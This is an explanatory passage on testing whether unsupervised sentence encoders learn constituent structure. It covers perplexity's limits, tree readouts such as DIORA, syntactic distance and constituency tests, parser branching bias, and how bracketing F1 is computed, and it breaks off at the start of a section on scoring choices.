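# Testing whether unsupervised sentence encoders recover constituent structure, and why perplexity does not answer the question

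## Constituents, sentence encoders and perplexity

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that other programs can use. Researchers often train encoders on raw text alone, which supplies words in order but no information about grammar. Linguists describe a sentence as phrases nested inside larger phrases. The vector does not directly show whether an encoder trained on raw text groups words into phrases. Good prediction of text, the usual mark of a good language model, does not show this either, because it is compatible with quite different groupings.

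### Constituents and trees

Take the sentence *I saw the man with the telescope*. Either the man had a telescope or the speaker looked through one. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, use it to show that one string of words can have two valid structures. With every group split into two parts, they look like this:

- Owner reading (the man had the telescope): `(I (saw (the (man (with (the telescope))))))`
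- Instrument reading (the speaker used the telescope): `(I ((saw (the man)) (with (the telescope))))`

Each pair of brackets encloses a constituent, a run of adjacent words that functions as one unit in the sentence. Any run of adjacent words is a span, whether or not it is a constituent. For example, *man with* is a span but is not a constituent in either reading.

Linguists have tests for telling the difference. Here are three of them, applied to *with the telescope* in the instrument reading:

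- Substitution: a shorter expression can take its place, as in *I saw the man that way*.
- Stand-alone answer: it can answer a question by itself. *How did you see the man? With the telescope.*
- Omission: the sentence survives without it, as *I saw the man*.

*Man with* fails all three tests. No pronoun can replace it, it can't answer a question, and removing it leaves *I saw the the telescope*. Substitution can also distinguish the two readings. In the owner reading, *him* can replace *the man with the telescope*, giving *I saw him*. In the instrument reading, those five words are not a unit, so *him* can replace only *the man*.

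The tests are rough. *The telescope* fails the omission test (*I saw the man with* is not a sentence), yet almost every analysis counts it as a constituent. A test can also wrongly suggest that a string is a constituent. *I saw the man on Monday and the woman on Tuesday* joins *the man on Monday* to a parallel string as if it were a unit, but most theories do not treat it as one. So linguists apply several tests and also look at where a group of words can occur. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, point out that *three parties from Brooklyn* can stand before the verb *arrive*, while *from* alone cannot.

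A constituency tree is the nested set of constituents of a sentence. It is binary if every constituent of more than one word splits into exactly two parts, as in both trees above. The telescope sentence has seven words and 21 spans of two or more words. A binary tree contains six of those spans, counting the whole sentence, and 132 such trees are possible. The two readings share four of their six constituents and differ only in how they group *man* with the words around it. Splitting off one word at a time from the left also produces the owner tree, and doing so requires no knowledge of English.

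Researchers check a model's trees against a treebank, a corpus whose sentences human annotators have given trees. The best known is the Penn Treebank. According to Jurafsky and Martin, treebanks are usually made by running a parser (a program that assigns trees) over each sentence and having linguists correct the output by hand. Fully manual annotation takes months or even years, according to Momen's *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024).

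A treebank also reflects annotation choices that a model cannot infer from raw text. The Penn Treebank's trees, for example, are very flat. Its annotators would typically place *saw*, *the man* and *with the telescope* side by side under one verb phrase, so *saw the man* would not be a constituent, although it is in the binary instrument tree. A corpus also normally records only one tree per sentence, so when a sentence is ambiguous, a model can lose marks for producing a different valid tree.

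### Encoders trained without trees

Encoders differ in how they turn words into a vector. Some read the words from left to right. A tree-structured encoder repeatedly combines two neighbouring vectors into one until a single vector represents the whole sentence. The order of these combinations forms a binary tree.

*Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (Kemal and Lieck, 2026) presents a recent example. Its model is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reproduce it. One component turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector. A second, the merger, combines two neighbouring vectors into one of the same size, and the model applies it repeatedly until one vector is left. A third component starts from that vector alone and undoes the merges along the same tree, and a fourth turns the recovered vectors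 back into tokens. The training objective also penalises the amount of information the vectors carry. Kemal and Lieck hypothesise that merging along constituents is the most efficient way to compress a sentence under these constraints, so that grammar emerges as a by-product.

That is a hypothesis about what compresses well, and it could be false. Kemal and Lieck themselves note that training a model only to reconstruct its input favours whatever structure is easiest to reconstruct, whether or not that structure is grammatical.

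"Unsupervised" here means trained without annotated trees. *Improving Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Maximizing Semantic Information* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines the task as building constituent structure without relying on linguistic annotations. An unsupervised model in this sense may still learn from other kinds of labels. Latent-tree models, for instance, learn to build trees while training on a task such as sentence classification. The term also does not always rule out the use of annotated trees when researchers choose settings. Kemal and Lieck kept annotated trees out of training and out of the selection and combination of their models, but they knew how the results scored against the correct trees when they chose how many models to retain.

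### Probabilities for trees and sentences

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for rewriting symbols as strings of words and other symbols. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) gives each rule a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for one symbol sum to 1. Four rules are enough for the telescope sentence if one leaves out *I* and treats *the man* and *with the telescope* as ready-made blocks. VP stands for verb phrase, NP for noun phrase, and every derivation starts from VP:

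| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| VP → saw NP | 0.7 |
| VP → VP with the telescope | 0.3 |
| NP → the man | 0.8 |
| NP → NP with the telescope | 0.2 |

The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules used in it, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Statistical Constituency Parsing*. In the instrument tree, the telescope attaches to the verb phrase, so the tree's probability is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168. In the owner tree, it attaches to the noun phrase, so the probability is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.112.

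A sentence's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its trees, here 0.168 + 0.112 = 0.28. (*Saw the man* without a telescope has probability 0.56, and strings with two or more telescopes account for the remaining 0.16.) Given the sentence, the instrument tree is more likely, with probability 0.168 / 0.28 = 60%.

A corpus without annotation contains sentences but no trees, so the traditional method of learning from raw text, as Chen and colleagues describe it, adjusts the rule probabilities to make the sentences as probable as possible on average. This objective depends only on each sentence's total probability, summed over its trees, and not on how that total is divided among them.

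### Perplexity

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a text. For a text of n tokens w₁ … wₙ:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ) = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model reads *I saw the man* and assigns the four words, each given the words before it, probabilities of 0.2, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.02. The product is 0.0001, so the perplexity is 0.0001^(−1/4) = 10. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. If the probability of *man* rises from 0.02 to 0.32, the perplexity falls to 5, but this doesn't show why the model improved. It may have started treating *the* as the start of a noun phrase, or it may only have learned that *man* often follows *the*.

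If we exchange the two attachment probabilities in the four-rule grammar, VP → VP with the telescope has probability 0.2 and NP → NP with the telescope has 0.3, and the other two rules become 0.8 and 0.7 respectively. The owner tree now has probability 0.168 and the instrument tree 0.112. The sentence still has probability 0.28, and every other string the grammar can generate also keeps its probability. The two grammars therefore have the same perplexity on any text, but they assign the higher probability to different trees for the telescope sentence.

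This is a contrived case, and structure can help prediction. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that begins *the contract ended with a loss of 7 cents after*. A model that looks back only two words has to predict *after* from *7 cents*, but a grammar can use the earlier words *contract* and *ended*, which are better clues. So a model that finds constituents may well achieve lower perplexity, but we can't safely infer from low perplexity that a model has found constituents.

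Even as a measure of prediction, perplexity allows comparison only under strict conditions. The test text must be the same, because some text is easier to predict, and it must be prepared the same way. Chen and colleagues, for example, remove punctuation before training, and comparing a perplexity on such text with one on punctuated text means little.

The vocabulary has to be identical too, according to *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). Perplexity depends on n, the number of tokens, which can change with the vocabulary. A second model might also give *I saw the man* a probability of 0.0001, but its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, might split *man* into *m* and *an*. The sentence would then have five tokens instead of four, and its perplexity would be 6.3 instead of 10, even though both models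 gave it the same probability.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show this with untrained models that give every token equal probability. The perplexity of such a model equals its vocabulary size, so the model with the smallest vocabulary scores best. A common remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which does not depend on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that untrained models with different tokenizers still get different scores after this correction. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more uncertainty per token, and these two effects do not generally cancel.

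### Masked models and pseudo-perplexity

Perplexity in the strict sense needs a model that gives a probability to a whole sentence. A left-to-right model does so by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it. A masked language model such as BERT is trained to predict a hidden token from the words on both sides, and multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token does not give the probability of the sentence.

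Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, proposed a substitute. Hide each token in turn, take the log-probability that the model gives to the correct one, and add these up. The total is the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL). Pseudo-perplexity then follows the familiar pattern:

pseudo-perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln P(wᵢ | all the other tokens) )

Pseudo-perplexity can differ from perplexity even when the model is perfect. Suppose a language has only two sentences, *Hong Kong* and *San Juan*, each occurring half the time. A perfect masked model that sees *Hong* predicts *Kong* with probability 1, and vice versa, and the same holds for *San* and *Juan*. Both sentences therefore score 1, so the scores sum to 2, although the probabilities of all sentences must sum to 1. The pseudo-perplexity is 1, while a perfect left-to-right model has a perplexity of about 1.4.

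A real masked model may give inconsistent probabilities for the same sentence. *CONTESTS* (2024) contains a two-word example in which each word is either y or n. One set of estimates, starting from the second word, implies a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 that both words are y. Another, starting from the first word, implies 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) attributes the problem to the model supplying more numbers than are needed. Three free numbers determine the probabilities of all four possible sentences in this example, but a model that predicts each word from the other supplies four, and nothing in its construction forces them to agree.

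Pseudo-perplexity can still rank sentences or track one model during training. But it should not be reported in the same column as ordinary perplexities, and Salazar and colleagues warn that it, too, is comparable only between models with the same subword vocabulary. The reconstruction accuracy of an autoencoder like Kemal and Lieck's is neither a perplexity nor a pseudo-perplexity, because the model reproduces a sentence it has already received in full.

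### Prediction, downstream tasks and structure

Perplexity measures how well an encoder predicts text, but an encoder can also be judged by how useful its vectors are for a downstream task. Williams and colleagues, for instance, feed the vectors of two sentences to a small classifier, which decides whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Testing a model on a downstream task is the only sure way to find out whether a change to the model helps with that task. *N-gram Language Models* notes that perplexity usually improves along with task performance but does not guarantee it. Task accuracy is no more direct a measure of constituent structure than perplexity, because a classifier may rely on individual words alone.

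Judging constituent structure requires testing for it directly, usually by obtaining a tree and comparing it with a reference tree. The standard score is bracketing F1, which measures how closely the spans in the two trees match. The source of the tree being scored matters a great deal.

An induced tree is one that the model produces itself. ST-Gumbel, one of the models that Williams and colleagues study, scores every pair of neighbouring words or phrases with a learned function, merges the best-scoring pair, and repeats until the tree is complete. Comparing induced trees with a treebank tests whether the model has found constituents.

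Another model in the same study, SPINN-PI-NT, cannot parse, so it needs a tree with every sentence. The supplied tree fixes the order in which the model combines words. Scoring those trees would evaluate only their source. Comparing the model's vectors when it is given parser output with those when it is given random trees tests whether correct structure is useful to an encoder, but not whether an encoder discovers that structure.

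The same architecture can learn its own merge order or be trained on supplied trees. Kemal and Lieck first train many copies that learn their own merge order. They then combine those copies' trees into one tree per sentence and train a new copy on the combined trees, so its trees are supplied, though no human drew them.

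## How a tree is read out of an encoder

An encoder produces vectors and scores, so comparing it with a treebank requires a tree readout, a procedure that turns those numbers into a tree. Some models have a readout built in, and for others researchers add one after training. In either case, both the encoder and the procedure may contribute to a tree's match with the treebank. None of the readouts below trains on annotated trees, unlike a supervised probe, a small model that learns from such trees to predict structure from hidden states.

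### Charts

The most thorough readout considers every span. *Unsupervised Latent Tree Induction with Deep Inside-Outside Recursive Autoencoders* (Drozdov, Verga and colleagues, 2019) describes DIORA, a model built around a chart, which is a table with one cell for each span. The paper's example, *the cat drank*, has six spans: the three words, *the cat*, *cat drank* and the whole sentence. It has two binary trees, ((the cat) drank) and (the (cat drank)).

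The inside pass fills the chart from short spans to long ones and gives each span k a vector a(k) and a score e(k). A single word gets a vector based on its pre-trained embedding and a score of 0. For each way of splitting a longer span k into a left part i and a right part j, the model computes a compatibility c and a weight w, then averages over the splits:

- c(i, j) = a(i)ᵀ S a(j) + e(i) + e(j)
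- w(i, j) = exp c(i, j) / Σ exp c(i′, j′), where the sum runs over all splits of k
- a(k) = Σ w(i, j) · Compose(a(i), a(j))
- e(k) = Σ w(i, j) · c(i, j)

S is a learned matrix and Compose is a small neural network. Suppose the first term of c is 2 for *the* with *cat*, 0.5 for *cat* with *drank*, 1 for *the cat* with *drank*, and 0.5 for *the* with *cat drank*. The two-word spans have only one split each, so their scores are 2 and 0.5. For the whole sentence, splitting before *drank* has compatibility 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, and splitting after *the* has 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1. The weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the sentence vector is a blend of both trees, mostly the first.

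The outside pass runs from the whole sentence down to the words and gives each span a second vector, which describes only its surroundings. To compute this vector for *the cat*, the model combines the inside vector of *drank* with the outside vector of the whole sentence, which is a learned constant because nothing surrounds the sentence. *Cat* could belong to *the cat* or to *cat drank*, so the model computes a vector for each possibility and again takes a weighted average.

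Training uses only the outside vectors of single words. The vector for *cat* contains information about *the* and *drank* but none about *cat*, and the model has to pick *cat* from 100 words sampled from the vocabulary. This objective includes no tree. Drozdov and colleagues hypothesized, as Kemal and Lieck later did, that following the true syntax is the most effective way to compress a sentence.

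To read out a single tree, DIORA uses the CKY algorithm, a dynamic program named after Cocke, Kasami and Younger. It works upwards through the chart and computes for each span

best(k) = max over all splits of [best(i) + best(j) + w(i, j)]

with best = 0 for single words. The algorithm records the winning split of each span and at the end follows these records down from the whole sentence. In the example, ((the cat) drank) totals 1 + 0.88 = 1.88 and (the (cat drank)) totals 1 + 0.12 = 1.12, so the first tree wins.

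A sentence of n words has (n³ − n)/6 combinations of a span and a split, so the computation in each pass grows with the cube of the length. Doubling the length of a long sentence takes about eight times the computation. This is still far less than scoring every tree separately would take, because the trees share their parts. A 20-word sentence has 1,330 such combinations and about 1.8 billion binary trees.

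DIORA trains without trees, and its objective does not reward constituents. But Drozdov and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking F1 against annotated trees from the Penn Treebank's validation section, so their choice of which version of the model to keep did reward constituents.

Kemal and Lieck's autoencoder also fills a chart while learning its own merge order, but it uses only an inside pass. It picks one split per span, whereas DIORA blends all the possible splits. A split scores higher when the network that undoes merges can recover the two parts more accurately from the merged vector.

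### Syntactic distance

A simpler readout needs only one number for each word or for each gap between words. *StructFormer* (Shen, Tay and colleagues, 2020) defines the syntactic distance between two neighbouring words as the height of the smallest constituent that contains both. In (I (saw (the man))), the distance is 3 between *I* and *saw*, 2 between *saw* and *the*, and 1 between *the* and *man*. Only the ranking of the distances matters, so 9, 4 and 0.2 describe the same tree.

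The idea goes back to the Parsing-Reading-Predict Network (PRPN), a left-to-right language model that Shen, Lin and colleagues (2017) presented in *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon*. One part of PRPN looks at a window of recent words and computes a distance d between each word and the one before it. The distances then limit how far back the model can look. A gate g(i, t) controls whether the model can use word i when it processes word t:

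- α(j, t) = (hardtanh((d_t − d_j) · τ) + 1) / 2
- g(i, t) = the product of α(j, t) over all words j between i and t

The function hardtanh cuts off values below −1 and above 1. With τ = 10, as in the experiments, α is 1 if d_t exceeds d_j by at least 0.1 and 0 if it falls short by at least 0.1. A single word whose distance is that much larger than d_t therefore blocks everything before it. In *the man laughed*, a larger distance at *laughed* than at *man* lets the model use the whole subject. If the larger distance were at *man*, the model could use only *man*. Because the gates vary continuously, the model can learn the distances from its errors in predicting words. When the same design was applied to characters instead of words, the distances tended to be larger at spaces, which are sensible places to split.

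*Ordered Neurons* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ON-LSTM, which gets its scores from its forget gates. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads word by word and keeps a memory vector. At each word, the forget gates determine how much of each number in that vector is kept. An ordinary LSTM sets these gates independently. ON-LSTM puts them in a fixed order and adds a master forget gate, which is the running total, from left to right, of the values in a softmax (positive numbers that sum to 1). This total always rises towards 1, so the model can't erase a late position without also erasing the earlier ones. Late positions therefore tend to hold information that lasts, such as what the whole clause is about.

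Suppose the memory has four positions and the softmax gives 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The master gate is then 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The word's score is the number of positions minus the sum of the gate values, or 4 − 2.7 = 1.3. This is roughly the number of positions the model erased. A word with softmax values 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 would score 2.7. The readout assumes that the model erases more when a larger constituent has just ended.

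PRPN and ON-LSTM use the same greedy parser. It finds the highest-scoring word, splits the sentence before that word, and repeats the procedure on each part. If the words in *some trees grow branches* get the scores 1, 2, 4 and 3, the parser first splits before *grow*, and the tree is ((some trees) (grow branches)).

The experimenter still has to choose which scores to use. ON-LSTM has three layers, each with its own master gate, and the trees read from the first, second and third layers have F1 scores of 20.0, 47.7 and 36.6 on the Penn Treebank test section. Shen and colleagues suggest that the first and third layers mainly capture local information because they sit next to the input and the output. That is plausible, but it took a treebank to show that the second layer was the one to use.

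Zhang (2020), in *Latent Tree Learning with Ordered Neurons*, found a further limitation of scores from a left-to-right model by retraining ON-LSTM five times and examining the trees. In a clause such as *before prices stabilize*, the model tends to put the highest split before the verb, so the three words do not form a constituent. The five models did this in 67% to 90% of 30 sampled subordinate clauses, while the treebank's trees never did. Zhang explains that *before* could also begin a phrase like *before noon*, and the model must score it without access to the words that follow. A verb almost always starts a verb phrase, so it gets a high score.

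### Automated constituency tests

Cao, Kitaev and Klein (2020), in *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests*, automated the linguists' tests for constituents. Their program applies fixed templates to every span. These are the results for a constituent and a non-constituent of *I saw the man with the telescope*:

| Test | *the man* | *man with* |
|---|---|---|
| Clefting | it was the man that I saw with the telescope | it was man with that I saw the the telescope |
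| Coordination | I saw the man and the man with the telescope | I saw the man with and man with the telescope |
| Substitution | I saw it with the telescope | I saw the it the telescope |
| Move to front | the man, I saw with the telescope | man with, I saw the the telescope |
| Move to end | I saw with the telescope the man | I saw the the telescope man with |

Clefting also has a version with *is*, and substitution has versions with *ones* and *did so*, which makes eight tests per span. An acceptability model estimates the probability that each new sentence is grammatical. A span's score is the average of these probabilities, and a tree's score is the sum of its spans' scores. CKY finds the binary tree with the highest score. If the span scores are good estimates of the probability that a span is a constituent, this tree has the highest expected number of correct constituents.

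The choice between the two readings of the telescope sentence depends on the constituents they do not share. Suppose *the man* scores 0.6 and *saw the man* 0.3, while *the man with the telescope* scores 0.7 and *man with the telescope* 0.1. The instrument reading has the higher total, 0.9 to 0.8, although the highest-scoring span of the four belongs to the owner reading.

The acceptability model needs no human judgements. Cao and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a masked language model similar to BERT, to distinguish five million real news sentences from corrupted ones. They made the corrupted sentences by shuffling, swapping, dropping or moving words, or by generating text from a model that predicts each word from only the one before it. The trained model does poorly at judging example sentences from linguistics publications. Its correlation with the published judgements is 0.21, against 0.73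 for a version trained on such examples. Yet it parses about 6 F1 points better than that version. Cao and colleagues think this is because a failed constituency test looks more like a random corruption than like a linguist's carefully built bad sentence.

With this model the parser reaches 48.2 F1 on the Penn Treebank test section. A refinement step raises the score to 62.8, averaged over four runs. In this step, the parser builds trees for a batch of sentences. Training then raises the acceptability of every test on a span inside those trees and lowers it for every other span. The cycle then repeats with the next batch.

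Cao and colleagues conclude that requiring a well-formed tree supplies substantial information. Before refinement, no single test exceeds 21 F1 when each span is scored separately, and the coordination test accepts 46% of non-constituents. Refinement then feeds information from the trees back into the grammaticality model, which changes what the tests measure. *Did so* stands in for verb phrases, but the test that uses it accepts 17% of prepositional phrases before refinement and 73% afterwards. The refined model's output is better understood as a guess about whether a span is a constituent than as a judgement of grammar.

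The templates also affect which errors the parser makes. It often brackets *1,200 cars* in *about 1,200 cars*, where the treebank groups *about 1,200*. Replacing *1,200 cars* with *it* gives *about it*, which sounds fine, whereas *about 1,200* passes only the coordination test. The method uses no annotated trees, but as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, it relies on linguists' knowledge of which tests to run.

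A later method replaces the templates with a large language model. In *Unsupervised Parsing by Searching for Frequent Word Sequences*, Chen, Bollegala and colleagues (2024) prompt GPT-3.5 to rephrase a sentence, for example as a question, in the passive or in another tense, while keeping who did what to whom. A span's score is the share of the rewrites that contain it intact, and the best tree is again the one with the highest total. *An apple* appears intact in all six of their sample rewrites of *John ate an apple this evening*. *John ate*, which is not a constituent, appears in two, but so does the verb phrase *ate an apple*. Chen and colleagues found across languages that phrases naming participants stay intact more often than equally long phrases describing events.

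Their results also show that changing the readout can change the score substantially, even with the same language model. When they asked GPT-3.5 to write out a bracketed tree, it scored 36.2 F1 in English and 5.1 in Chinese. Trees inferred from which spans survived in its rewrites scored 52.9 and 48.7. A low score can therefore mean that the readout understates what the model can do.

### Structure that comes from the parser

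The opposite error is to credit the model with structure that the readout added. *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019) examined the greedy parser used by PRPN and ON-LSTM. Several other studies had also adopted this parser, including *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models* (2018), a replication of PRPN.

The first test used an ordinary LSTM with two layers, as many parameters as ON-LSTM and the same training text, but no ordering of its memory. The parser took the sum of the forget gate values at each word as that word's score. The test also used a mirror-image parser, which splits after the highest-scoring word instead of before it.

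| Source of scores | Split | F1, sentences of up to 10 words | F1, test section |
|---|---|---|---|
| ON-LSTM, second layer | before the word | 65.1 | 47.7 |
| LSTM, both layers | before the word | 60.1 | 47.0 |
| LSTM, both layers | after the word | 46.3 | 33.8 |

On the test section, the special architecture scores 0.7 points higher than the ordinary one. Moving the split from one side of the word to the other lowers the score by 13.2 points. So either an ordinary LSTM tracks phrases about as well as a model designed to do so, or the parser accounts for part of both scores.

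Dyer and colleagues then proved that the parser can't produce every tree. Their example is *some trees grow branches leftwards*, with the structure ((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards)). To separate *some trees* from the rest, *grow* must have the highest score in the sentence. But *grow* then also has the highest score in *grow branches leftwards*, so the parser separates it from *branches leftwards* and returns (grow (branches leftwards)), whatever the other scores are. After any split in the middle of a span, the parser separates the first word of the right-hand part from the rest of that part. If single words are left unbracketed, the parser can produce exactly those trees whose bracketing never contains a closing bracket followed directly by two opening ones.

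Five words have 14 binary trees, and the parser can reach 13. The number of reachable trees for n words is

aₙ = 2aₙ₋₁ + Σ aₖ₋₁ · aₙ₋ₖ, with k running from 3 to n − 1 and a₁ = a₂ = 1

The first term counts trees that split off the first or last word, and the sum counts those that split in the middle. The formula printed in the paper starts the sum at k = 2, which counts some trees twice and gives three trees for three words, where only two exist. The share of reachable trees shrinks with length, from 97 of 132 for seven words to 2,327 of 4,862 for ten. Both readings of the telescope sentence are among the 97.

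The parser also favours some of the trees it can produce over others. In a three-word sentence, if the highest score is at the second word, the parser splits before that word and returns (1 (2 3)). It returns the same tree if the highest score is at the first word, and ((1 2) 3) only if it is at the third. With random scores, the right-branching tree is therefore twice as likely as the left-branching one. In longer sentences, a span of two or more words at the right edge is likewise twice as likely to become a constituent as a span of the same length at the left edge.

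English trees mostly branch to the right, so this preference raises F1. Dyer and colleagues simulated trees that contain no information about the sentence. On the test section, random trees from the greedy parser have an expected F1 of 19.9, compared with 18.3 when all binary trees are equally likely and 16.8 for the mirror-image parser. On sentences of up to ten words, the figures are 37.5, 33.7 and 31.6.

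These differences are much smaller than the 13.2 points between the two LSTM results, so branching preference may not explain all of that drop. An LSTM that forgets at phrase boundaries does so when it reads the first word of the new phrase. The split therefore belongs before that word, and the mirror-image parser puts it in the wrong place. The bias alone also does not explain the LSTM's 47.0, since random scores get only 19.9. But the right-branching baseline, which uses no model, gets 39.8 in the same evaluation. The LSTM's lead of about 7 points over that baseline is hard to interpret because the parser already favors right-branching trees.

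### Measuring branching bias

The analysis by Dyer and colleagues applies to one parser. Li, Liu and colleagues devised a test that works for any readout in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). They reverse the word order of every sentence, and the reference trees to match, which turns a right-branching language into a left-branching one. If the readout involves a trained model, they train a new one on the reversed text. An unbiased method should score about the same on both versions, so the difference in F1, called the branching gap, measures the bias.

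To locate its source, they replaced parts of the process with random numbers. Giving the parser random scores isolates the parser's contribution. Computing the scores from random features (the hidden vectors or attention weights that a readout normally uses) isolates the contribution of the choice of feature, provided the parser is unbiased. If the parser and the feature are both unbiased, the remaining contribution comes from the trained model.

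| Part tested | F1, English | F1, reversed English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser: right-branching baseline | 35.82 | 10.40 | +25.42 |
| Parser: MART | 26.11 | 15.41 | +10.70 |
| Parser: gap-based | 18.30 | 18.27 | +0.03 |
| Feature: attention to earlier words | 20.44 | 13.17 | +7.27 |
| Feature: attention to all words | 18.33 | 18.38 | −0.05 |
| Model: BERT | 24.93 | 25.23 | −0.30 |
| Model: GPT-2 | 23.85 | 26.09 | −2.24 |
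| Model: LSTM | 28.72 | 26.22 | +2.50 |

The greedy parser of PRPN and ON-LSTM has a gap of +3.22, which agrees with Dyer and colleagues. MART, the top-down parser of *Perturbed Masking*, has a much larger gap. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) reported that BERT outperformed most models designed for unsupervised parsing. Li and colleagues ran MART on a BERT that they had trained on a smaller corpus, and it scored 35.82 on English and 19.52 on reversed English. The English score equals that of the right-branching baseline. Both scores are above those that MART gets from random numbers, so their BERT does contribute something, but the English score alone would overstate how much.

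Attention can bias the tree before parsing begins. In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, each word attends only to itself and earlier words, so attention is split among few words at the start of the sentence and among many later on. Li and colleagues suggest that this makes the scores larger near the start, so the parser splits there first and produces a right-branching tree. Their test used random weights, so the effect does not come from anything the model learned about English.

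The results for the trained models are less clear. GPT-2 and the LSTM have gaps of similar size in opposite directions, but GPT-2's score on ordinary English varied by about 1.5 points between training runs. Li and colleagues accept that noise may have affected these results.

The effect of a preference for right-branching trees depends on the treebank. With random scores, MART gains 10.39 points from this preference in Chinese but loses 8.12 in German, where the right-branching baseline does better on reversed text. A method tuned on English could therefore make a model seem to have learned English syntax but not German syntax, when the difference comes from the parser.

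Reversal detects only a bias toward one side. A parser biased toward balanced trees does equally well in both directions. With random scores, another parser that Li and colleagues tested gets about 21.4 F1 in each direction, against 18.3 for random trees, and they suspect it has such a bias. A fair comparison therefore also needs the readout's score on random input.

### Scoring gaps or spans

The greedy parser is limited because the highest-scoring word stays in one of the two parts after a split and so determines the next split too. Dyer and colleagues propose scoring the gaps between words, or whole spans, instead. Once the parser splits at a gap, that gap lies in neither part and can't affect later splits. With gap scores of 1, 4, 2 and 3, the parser splits *some trees grow branches leftwards* first after *trees* and then after *branches*, which gives the tree it could not produce from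 word scores. Every binary tree corresponds to some order of the gaps.

Random gap scores make some trees more likely than others. Four words have three gaps, and the middle gap scores highest in a third of all orderings, so random scores give the balanced tree ((1 2) (3 4)) a third of the time. A uniform choice among the five possible trees would give it only a fifth. The remaining bias favors neither left-branching nor right-branching trees, which is why the gap-based parser passes the reversal test.

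Dyer and colleagues saw no obvious quantity in an ordinary network that could serve as a gap score. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, used the difference between the representations of two neighbouring words. They had noticed that words in the same phrase often attend to similar parts of the sentence. Their method compares each word's hidden vector or attention distribution with that of the next word and splits the sentence where the difference is largest. The language model needs no further training.

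The method requires choosing a representation and a distance measure. In Kim and colleagues' study, a 12-layer model has 12 hidden vectors, which can be used with three distance measures, and 156 attention distributions (12 heads and their average in each layer), which can be used with two. That makes 348 possible readouts, and the researchers used a validation set with trees to choose the best one for each model. The trees therefore affect which vectors or attention distributions are read as syntax, although they aren't used to train the model.

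Kim and colleagues also turned the preference for right-branching trees into an explicit setting. They add a bonus to each gap score, largest at the first gap and falling evenly to zero at the last:

new dᵢ = dᵢ + λ · (average of all d) · (1 − (i − 1)/(m − 1))

Here m is the number of gaps and λ sets the strength of the bonus. With λ = 0 there is no bias toward either side, and the biased version uses λ = 1.5. Reporting both shows how much of a score depends on the bias. A further control applies the same readouts to a network with random weights, which shows how much F1 the method can produce without training.

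Charts and constituency tests score whole spans, so they avoid the greedy parser's problem, but the trees they produce can still include structure that did not come from the encoder. For example, DIORA often attached the final punctuation mark in the wrong place, so Drozdov and colleagues added a rule that always attaches it at the top of the tree. On the Penn Treebank test section with punctuation, this rule raised the average F1 from 48.9 to 55.7 without any change to the trained model.

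## How an induced tree is scored

Researchers usually score an induced tree by counting how many of its spans also occur in the treebank's tree for the same sentence. They first have to decide several details of the count, which can change a score on the Penn Treebank by more than 20 points.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the predicted tree has P spans, the reference tree has R, and M spans occur in both.

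- precision = M / P, the share of predicted spans that are in the reference
- recall = M / R, the share of reference spans that the model found
- F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2M / (P + R)

Papers usually report F1 multiplied by 100. Single words belong to every tree, so they don't count as spans here. Phrase labels don't affect the score, because most of these models don't produce any.

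In *the old man saw the dog*, the reference constituents are *the old man*, *saw the dog* and *the dog*. Any binary tree over these six words has four multiword spans, not counting the whole sentence.

| Tree | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching: (the (old (man (saw (the dog))))) | 2 | 50 | 67 | 57 |
| Left-branching: (((((the old) man) saw) the) dog) | 1 | 25 | 33 | 29 |
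| Best binary: ((the (old man)) (saw (the dog))) | 3 | 75 | 100 | 86 |

The best binary tree contains every constituent in the reference but scores only 86, because the reference leaves *the old man* flat. A binary tree must group either *the old* or *old man*, and either grouping adds a span that the reference lacks.

Real treebanks impose the same kind of ceiling. *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction* (Kim, Dyer and Rush, 2019) reports a ceiling of 84.3 for the Penn Treebank test section. *An Empirical Comparison of Unsupervised Constituency Parsing Methods* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2020) reports 83.3 for English but only 62.5 for the Japanese Keyaki Treebank. In the latter paper's tests without punctuation, DIORA scored 47.8 in English and 35.1 in Japanese, which are nearly the same share of each language's ceiling (57% and 56%).

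### Choices that change the score

In *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*, Kim, Rush and colleagues (2019) looked at about twenty papers on grammar induction and found that almost no two used the same setup.

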